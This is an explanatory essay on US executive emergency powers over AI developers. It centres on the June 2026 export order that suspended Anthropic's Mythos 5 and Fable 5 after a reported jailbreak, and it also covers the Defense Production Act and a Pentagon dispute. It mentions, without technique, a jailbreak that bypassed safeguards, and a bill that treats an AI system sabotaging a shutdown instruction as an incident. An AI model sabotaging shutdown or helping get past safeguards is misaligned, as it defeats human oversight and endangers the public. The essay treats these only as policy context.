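# Executive discretion over AI: broad emergency powers and the risk of arbitrary or favouritism-driven use

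## What executive discretion, delegation and emergency power mean

Executive discretion over artificial intelligence is the freedom of a president, a minister or a government agency to choose whether, when and how to act against an AI system or its developer, within legal limits. It matters most when there is little time. Suppose an official reads a report that a publicly released model gives ordinary users working instructions for breaking into the control systems of water plants. The testers have run their test only twice, and the company disputes the result. A hearing would take weeks and a new regulation months, while more people use the model every day. The official can order the company to switch the model off now and risk being wrong, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. But an official who can give such an order in one evening can also use it against a company whose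 founder has insulted the president, or spare one that has donated to the president's party.

In the United States, discretion usually comes from delegation, in which a legislature grants decision-making power to the executive by statute. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) is mainly about handing decisions to AI systems, but it also sets out the older law of government agencies. Legislators delegate because agencies know more about their field than the legislators who create them and the judges who review them. But agencies may drift towards aims that the legislators did not share, and their greater knowledge makes the drift hard to detect.

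An emergency power is a power that becomes available, or is freed from ordinary procedure, once an official finds that an emergency or a national-security threat exists. Its scope depends largely on who may make that finding and what they must find. When Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in late 2026, the declaration had no legal force because only the president has that power (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One such incident, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, is a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down. Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce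 Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because a risk is a forecast, this condition leaves the official more room for judgement than a requirement that an event has already occurred.

### Arbitrary action, favouritism and honest error

People who distrust executive power over AI tend to run three faults together. Invented cases help to pull them apart.

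Action is arbitrary when it lacks a stated standard, adequate evidence or consistency between like cases, even if the decision-maker bears no one any ill will. For example, a minister might see an alarming demonstration of a coding model at a meeting and order the model off the market the same day, although nobody has set a threshold or run a test. A rival's equally capable model might stay on sale because nobody mentioned it at the meeting.

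Favouritism is treating a firm better or worse because of its loyalty, payments, speech or connections rather than the risk it poses. For example, two companies release models that fail the same published test for help with biological weapons, by about the same margin. The agency suspends the model whose maker has criticised the government and gives the other company, a large donor, six months to fix the problem. The order against the critic rests on a published standard and good evidence, so it looks sound on its own, and the favouritism is visible only when someone compares the two cases.

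In a case of honest error, the agency has a published threshold, applies it to everyone, and suspends a model whose results exceed it. A month later, an engineer discovers that the scoring software counted refusals as successful attacks. The suspension was an expensive mistake for the company, but the agency had not made up a rule for the occasion or favoured any company.

The English philosopher John Locke (1690) made much the same distinctions in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He argued that rulers must govern by "promulgated standing laws", not by decrees invented for the occasion, and that those laws must apply equally to "the favourite at court" and to the countryman at his plough. He treated a prince's honest mistakes more gently, as he thought that people overlook them if the prince's conduct generally serves the public.

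These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A duty to publish the standard and the evidence will expose the minister who acted on a demonstration, but it will do much less about the agency with the donor, which can write an excellent justification for the suspension it chose. Demanding reasons and comparing files will not eliminate honest errors, so the practical remedy for those is to make orders quick to reverse. A mistaken order is weak evidence of abuse, since any power to act before the facts are known will produce some mistakes, and a correct order does not show that the official had proper motives. Outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies from an unexplained letter telling a company to withdraw its model.

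### The ordinary path, and the ways around it

American law normally requires officials to explain their decisions through set procedures. Congress passes a statute, which must contain some guiding principle and must be clear if it delegates a question of vast economic or political significance to an agency. The agency then makes rules under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, citing its legal authority and giving the substance of the proposed rule or the issues involved. It accepts written comments from anyone interested, then issues the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. It must usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

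Companies and others harmed by the agency's action can then go to court. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, judges must set aside final agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", exceeds the agency's statutory authority, breaks the required procedure or violates the Constitution. They can also postpone the action during the case if necessary to prevent irreparable injury. A company whose main product is offline may benefit more from a postponement than from winning the case two years later.

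Judges usually cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons at the time, rather than plausible ones its lawyers found afterwards. Caputo describes this "hard look" review as a way to make up for what judges do not know. Froomkin (2023) argues in *The Death of Administrative Law* that Congress can safely delegate discretion because the duty to give reasons ties officials to the considerations Congress chose. He also argues that the Supreme Court has been retreating from that duty, and that this shifts power from Congress to the president even as the Court claims to be limiting delegation.

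The official with the Friday report cannot use the ordinary process. Several alternatives exist, and they differ in how much of that process they remove.

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and includes that finding and brief reasons in the rule. The exception seems to fit a dangerous model already in public use. Using it saves months, but the agency still has to defend its finding before a judge.

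A separate exception covers any "military or foreign affairs function". Where it applies, none of section 553's requirements apply, including the statement of basis and purpose, but courts can still review the agency's action. In its recommendation 73-5, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, proposed limiting this exception to matters that an executive order specifically requires officials to keep secret. In other cases, national-interest factors would count towards good cause. The broad exception remains in force.

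Congress can also exempt a whole programme from the Act, but the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that it must do so expressly. It has done this for export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions, with two exceptions, from the Act's provisions on rule-making, hearings and judicial review. The exemption has nothing to do with AI. The National Academies describe a similar exemption from judicial review in the 1979 export statute.

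| Ordinary safeguard | Good cause | Military or foreign affairs function | Export-control statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice and comment | Falls away | Falls away | Falls away |
| Written reasons | Brief reasons for the shortcut | No duty under section 553 | No duty under section 553 |
| 30-day wait | Falls away if the agency publishes good cause | Falls away | Falls away |
| Court review for arbitrary action | Remains | Remains | Falls away |

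The choice of legal route matters more than the word "emergency". An official who relies on good cause avoids little except delay, while one who relies on export law also avoids the test for arbitrary action. The Commerce Department relied on export law in June 2026 when it restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a restriction mentioned in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

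A company can still argue that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The textile company Changji Esquel tried the statutory argument after Commerce put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions, on a finding of forced labour that the company denied. It asked for an injunction while the case ran. The trial court refused because the argument was unlikely to succeed, and the appeals court upheld the refusal (D.C. Circuit, 2022; MLex, *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case*, 2022). Moloney (2025) wants to protect Commerce's authority over the list but grants that the listings often lack transparency and receive limited review. Moloney adds that the listings involve prolonged delays, so freedom from procedure does not by itself make an agency fast.

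### With Congress, in its silence, and against it

The Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies. American lawyers turn to a 1952 Supreme Court case for questions about the president's own power. During the Korean War, President Truman faced a strike that he believed would deprive the war effort of steel, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the nation's steel mills. A statute already allowed him to send the strikers back to work for eighty days, but he disliked that law, which Congress had passed over his veto, and did not use it. The Court ruled against him by six to three.

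The lasting opinion in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* was Jackson's (1952) concurrence, in which he reasoned that presidential power rises or falls with what Congress has done. According to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*, dozens of later cases cite his scheme.

The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, and anyone who challenges the action carries a heavy burden. An example would be an order under the export-control statute that stops a company from sending a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a foreign buyer, provided the statute covers the export.

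When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. A presidential order to shut down a rogue model for its American users would probably fall in this zone if no statute supported it. Congress has not granted a specific shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

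When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach. For example, the export statute requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations. A president who rewrote those regulations to cover AI models and deliberately told neither committee would be defying an express instruction from Congress.

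Jackson put the steel seizure in this weakest position because Congress had already legislated on the taking of private property, and Truman had followed none of the three routes it provided. By the same reasoning, a statute that gives the president a shutdown power over AI on stated conditions would strengthen any order that meets the conditions. But it can also narrow the president's power, since it would probably weaken any order that does not meet them. The president could no longer argue that Congress had not addressed the question.

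That depends on Congress legislating. Jackson warned that only Congress can prevent the loss of its emergency powers. In mid-September 2026, with several AI bills pending, the House had one week of business left before a break until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, WLRN reported.

### Speed against concentration

The argument that legislatures are too slow is older than the United States. Locke used the word "prerogative" for a ruler's power to serve the public by his own judgement where the law gives no direction, "and sometimes even against it". He wrote that legislatures do not always sit, are too numerous and too slow for executive action, and cannot foresee every accident. He gave the example of a fire, where it may be right to pull down an innocent man's house to stop the flames next door from spreading, though a strict reading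 of the law forbids it.

Locke's support for executive discretion had limits. He expected the discretion to last only until the legislature could conveniently meet, at least on matters the legislature was able to deal with. He held that a legislature may never transfer its law-making power, which would rule out much modern delegation. He also repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors treat their actions as precedents. American law has not adopted the power Locke gave the executive to act against statutes; Jackson wrote that the executive has only the powers delegated to it.

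Alexander Hamilton made the American case for speed while campaigning for the new Constitution. In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton (1788) argued that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more readily from one person than from a larger group, and that a feeble executive means bad government. He also thought that a single executive is safer because the public knows whom to blame, whereas members of a council can each say that the others overruled them. These two claims are in some tension, because he counts secrecy as an advantage but people must find out what happened before they can assign blame. A confidential letter to one AI company can be sent as quickly as Hamilton wanted, but it gives the public little to judge.

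Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 47*, called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held it and whether or not they were elected. An official who sets the limit on acceptable danger, finds that a particular AI model exceeds it, and orders the model off the market, with no court able to review the finding, exercises some of all three powers. Madison would not have condemned such an order automatically, because he objected only where those who held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another. He spent most of the essay showing that the British constitution and the American states constantly mixed their powers. By his test, the order is tolerable if Congress set the limit beforehand or a court can review the finding soon afterwards, and it becomes harder to defend as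 each of those safeguards is removed.

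## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong safeguards to stop people using it to break into software. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order by letter, and within hours nobody could use either model. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, before any court had ruled on it. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) calls the order the government's most significant intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

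### Eighteen days offline

The order followed a warning from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards, and the government learned of the report. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, other companies also gave warnings.

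Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access to it. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with any entity incorporated elsewhere, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm for a customer that later sued over the order.

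The order did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take the model away from Americans as well. This reading fits an unnamed official's remark to the news site Axios, relayed in the article, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

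Pressure to reverse the order built quickly. Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day.

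On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He could change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it also had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was open to the public. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling objects such as chips and code to controlling who may use a capability and for what purpose.

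Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing the department's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

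Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it of any malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Because these terms came out of private talks rather than a regulation, they bound only one company, and the official who had imposed the order would judge whether it complied.

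### The legal route

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm, can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement starts at once, without public rule-making. BIS sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The department uses them fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to specific customers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Public restrictions often follow. But the department had not previously applied such a letter to every foreigner who might use an AI model.

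Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used this power before. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

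Both grounds support the government's concern more than they support its order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But the law firm calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person, whatever the country or use, unprecedented. Under the order, a dentist in Oslo needed the same licence as an intelligence officer in Moscow. Commerce could reply that a list of countries is of little use when the company cannot tell who its users are. That reply is partly persuasive, but Anthropic told Semafor that it already blocked access from inside China, so it could sort users by location to some extent.

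The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. It covered, for example, a programmer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question, a Canadian on a temporary work visa who asks the same question from Seattle, and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who works directly on the model's weights. The legal arguments differ across these cases.

The programmer in Toronto comes under the ordinary meaning of export, which is sending or taking an item out of the United States. That definition is hard to apply because the model stays on its servers and only text crosses the border. For the two Canadians in the United States, Commerce needed the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

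The engineer is the easiest case for the government, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes this point in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), but he adds that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. It would also not affect ordinary users, since they never receive the weights. To cover the Canadian in Seattle, Commerce had to show that answering a prompt releases technology.

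### Does answering a prompt release technology?

BIS's past statements weaken the department's position. In a 2016 rule, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that treating the exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch".

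The department had also been consistent about cloud services, where customers run software on someone else's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Critics of the order read the bill as evidence that BIS lacked that power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law.

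Commerce's best answer to the 2016 rule is that a model's replies, taken together, reveal its technology because they can be used for distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, and may gain much of the original's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this argument, since it has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models.

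The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make handing over object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a prompt a release either.

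Commerce could say that the exclusion for object code was a deliberate choice and that nobody has made a similar choice for AI models. But distillation takes many queries, and the order also covered someone who asked a single question. The argument about distillation would better support limits on bulk use, or a ban on particular laboratories.

Rozenshtein raises another theory that avoids the trouble with "release". The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Working attack code written by a model might qualify, and the model plainly releases its answer to the user. However, Lutnick named no controlled items that the models might help someone build, and he restricted the models themselves rather than dangerous answers. Since most answers are not dangerous, a ban on all foreign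 use makes sense only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the ones that are.

Even if a model's reply counts as a release, the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this exception as a plausible defense for the company.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face three days after the order, before the letter was public. The essay, written with the letter available, called it "novel and uncertain". The second judgement seems more accurate as applied to ordinary users. Commerce had a good case for controlling the weights and a respectable one for controlling certain outputs, but it had to stretch both to justify what it did.

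### How serious was the flaw?

The case for a precautionary ban depends on facts that the two sides dispute. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, posted the fullest early account from the government's side on 13 June. He drew on conversations with people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post.

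According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He refused, and they imposed the control "reluctantly". Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyber weapon was almost certainly serious. Anthropic's own conduct supports his argument. The company had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and kept it from wide release. It was relying on the safeguards to make a public version acceptable, so a hole in them undercut its reason for releasing Fable 5.

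Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In its later tests, several less capable models matched Fable 5 in finding the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could do the same. Anthropic said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. It warned that government recalls over flaws like this one would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

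These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sacks was concerned with the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block, and Anthropic with what the demonstration had obtained despite them. Both can be right about the demonstration and still disagree about how much worse the next one might be. Anthropic's evidence is more specific, and others could check it by running the same tests, but the company is an interested party and its evidence covers only the reported technique. Sacks offered no public test results for his more alarming claim.

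Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic sums up CAISI's view accurately, that view is awkward for the department. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

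The alleged refusal matters just as much, because an order looks more reasonable if the company had a fair chance to act first. Anthropic did not mention a request to withdraw the model in either of its statements. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. If that was the first contact, the request, the refusal and the order all happened that day. Anthropic said that evening the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw.

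A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This may have been another reason for the order, and it would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

### Questions from Congress, and a lawsuit

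On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, and whether he had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw before issuing the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what it would take to lift the restriction. They set a deadline of 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published an answer.

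Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a partial explanation of the order on 14 July at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he asked for a large increase in enforcement money and did not mention Anthropic, but committee members raised the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal agreement.

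Kessler's answer concerned is-informed letters in general and addressed only part of what the House members had asked. They had pointed to section 4817(b)(2) of the same statute, which in their reading requires consultation between departments and public notice before officials treat something as an emerging technology. Commerce could argue that an interim control is meant to come before that slower process, but then it would matter when the process starts. The models were back on sale before that question arose.

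When asked whether the order had followed a call from Amazon's chief executive, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the call. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job. He added that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they stayed out of the government's voluntary scheme for sharing models before release. His testimony appears to be the fullest official explanation on the public record, which does not include the evaluation he described.

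A court might have forced the government to defend its reading of export law. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued mainly that the department had exceeded its statutory powers, which it could still do even though export law is exempt from ordinary judicial review. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

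Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption. She has an interest in saying so, but the legal position supports her. No judge decided whether answering a prompt can be an export, so the department can use the same theory again. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* warns that enforcement decisions of this kind can build up until they work like a rule, before anyone has written one.

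### The evidence on motive

Some of the record fits the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic:

- The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, in a dispute over military uses of its models.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and said that events were proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out. This is weak evidence about Lutnick's reasons, since Hegseth may have had no part in the decision.
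- The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, as Rozenshtein notes. This is the most telling point, if the other models really were comparable.

Other facts fit a sincere worry about security:

- The warning came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic.
- Officials had considered export controls on Mythos some weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to it. They held off once Anthropic revoked the access, as Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports.
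- OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model in late June at the government's request. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under scrutiny, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order backed by penalties.
- Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes and said that the administration wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, which is roughly what happened. A government set on ruining Anthropic would hardly have let go after eighteen days, though one that wanted to teach it a lesson might have.

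None of this shows whether favouritism played a part, but the order could be arbitrary whatever its motive. The department published no threshold for recalling a model, and Lutnick did not specify the danger in his letter to Anthropic. He may have had good evidence that he kept secret, which would make the order less arbitrary than it looked from outside.

The public record does not include Amazon's report, any government evaluation from before 12 June, or the date officials first asked Anthropic to act. It also does not show whether anyone in government tried the same technique on GPT-5.5 before ordering Fable 5 off the market. If they did and GPT-5.5 produced the same results, the department would have to explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

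## Other powers the US executive has used or threatened against AI companies

The US executive can act against AI companies in other ways than export control. In the first half of 2026, officials also threatened Anthropic with a Korean War-era law, barred it from government systems, and asked OpenAI to hold back a model. The table lists the main powers. "Informal pressure" means requests, public criticism and threats that are not based on a particular statute.

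| Power | Trigger | What it allows | How long it lasts | Use on AI up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president judges a step necessary or appropriate for the national defense | Putting government orders first, forcing companies to take contracts, directing who gets goods and services, demanding information | No standard end date for an order, but most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it | Reporting duties under President Biden's 2023 order; a threat against Anthropic in February 2026 |
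| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Blocking or regulating dealings in which foreigners have an interest | One year, which the president can renew | No known order against a US AI developer |
| Supply-chain risk designation | An agency finds that a supplier endangers government systems | Excluding the supplier from government contracts | Until the agency withdraws it or a court blocks it | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, announced in February 2026 |
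| Export control | The Commerce Department finds a security risk in letting foreigners have an item | Requiring a licence for exports and for access by foreigners | Until the department withdraws it | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Informal pressure | None | Asking a company to delay, share or change a product | As long as the company goes along | The limited preview of GPT-5.6; the testing framework of August 2026 |

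None of these triggers requires an official to show that a model has harmed anyone or failed a published test.

IEEPA has played the smallest part so far. It would suit an order against an American company that sells a hostile government access to a model, but it suits a domestic shutdown badly because the threat must come largely from abroad. It also exempts "informational materials", an exemption Legion LegalTech invoked in its lawsuit over the June order. Reddie lists IEEPA among the laws that may bear on AI models, depending on how an administration uses them. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, quickly dismiss the idea that IEEPA could force US companies to submit their models for government review. They think this would take a stretched reading that courts would probably reject.

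### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the government get strategically necessary goods from private industry in an emergency. The Act is most commonly used to issue priority orders. If the Army and a hospital chain both want to run large jobs on the same AI model when its developer is short of computing power, a priority order requires the developer to run the Army's job first. The Army still gets the same product as other customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes this power as well established and notes that agencies use it regularly, including for software.

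The same section of the Act goes much further, letting the president require any company he finds capable to accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate goods, services and facilities among users on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. During the Korean War the government used this allocation power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Presidents Trump and Biden both used it during the coronavirus pandemic, for example to redirect vaccines and test kits. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents had otherwise barely used it since the 1950s. Few courts have therefore had to decide how far it reaches.

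A third power, in Title VII of the Act, lets the government take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and premises to gather information. According to Ball and Frazier, the government usually uses this power to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war.

These powers depend on what counts as "national defense", which the Defense Production Act defines broadly to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the Act's terms cover even renewable energy. On 22 October 2026, President Trump found that oil production and refining were essential to national defense, which could open up federal money for pipelines and fuel storage, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold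 War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. An official who wanted to act against a model that helps people attack water plants would have little trouble classing the case as protection of critical infrastructure. Finding a suitable power in the Act would be harder, because its provisions are mainly for getting companies to produce things, and few deal with making them stop.

*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used the widening definition to subsidise favoured industries. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most intervention of this kind, and the complaint is more about subsidies than orders. But it is relevant to AI too, because such a wide definition does little to stop a president from helping one company but not its rival.

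President Biden was the first to apply the Defense Production Act to AI developers. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Act's information-gathering power to make companies report on their training of powerful models, the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and how they protected the models' weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

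Reporting test results is a much smaller demand than handing over the model. Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any part of the Defense Production Act. Title I concerns contracts and production for defence, Title III pays companies to expand production, and they call Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest of the Act. Their reading seems right for a rule that every new model must pass a government test before release. It is less certain for a single model closely linked to a defence programme, and the Pentagon had such a link in mind in February 2026.

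### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out certain uses, including autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum giving the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

Relations worsened after the military reportedly used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to some reports, people at Anthropic had asked questions about it, and a speaker in a discussion published by Lawfare said this had caused alarm at the Pentagon.

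On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened that if the company did not give way by Friday, they would declare it a supply-chain risk and use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway. Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War with Anthropic* (2026) gives the deadline as 5:01 pm on 27 February. Amodei refused to drop the limits on mass domestic surveillance and on lethal autonomous weapons.

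The Pentagon said publicly that it should be free to use the model for anything the law allows. Its spokesman agreed that the uses Amodei feared would be unlawful, but the two sides also disagreed about who would interpret the limits. Suppose an intelligence unit wants Claude to sort millions of location records bought from data brokers, and its lawyers say this is lawful analysis. Under the old terms, Anthropic could object that it is mass surveillance, but "any lawful use" would leave the decision to the unit's lawyers.

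The Pentagon has a reasonable case, since a military that must consult a supplier about its operations has lost some control of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected more broadly in October that "you can't give models the control over humans". Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, because officials may interpret the law loosely and Congress has written few rules for military AI. Rozenshtein blames the whole fight on the lack of rules, and suggests that Anthropic would be far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

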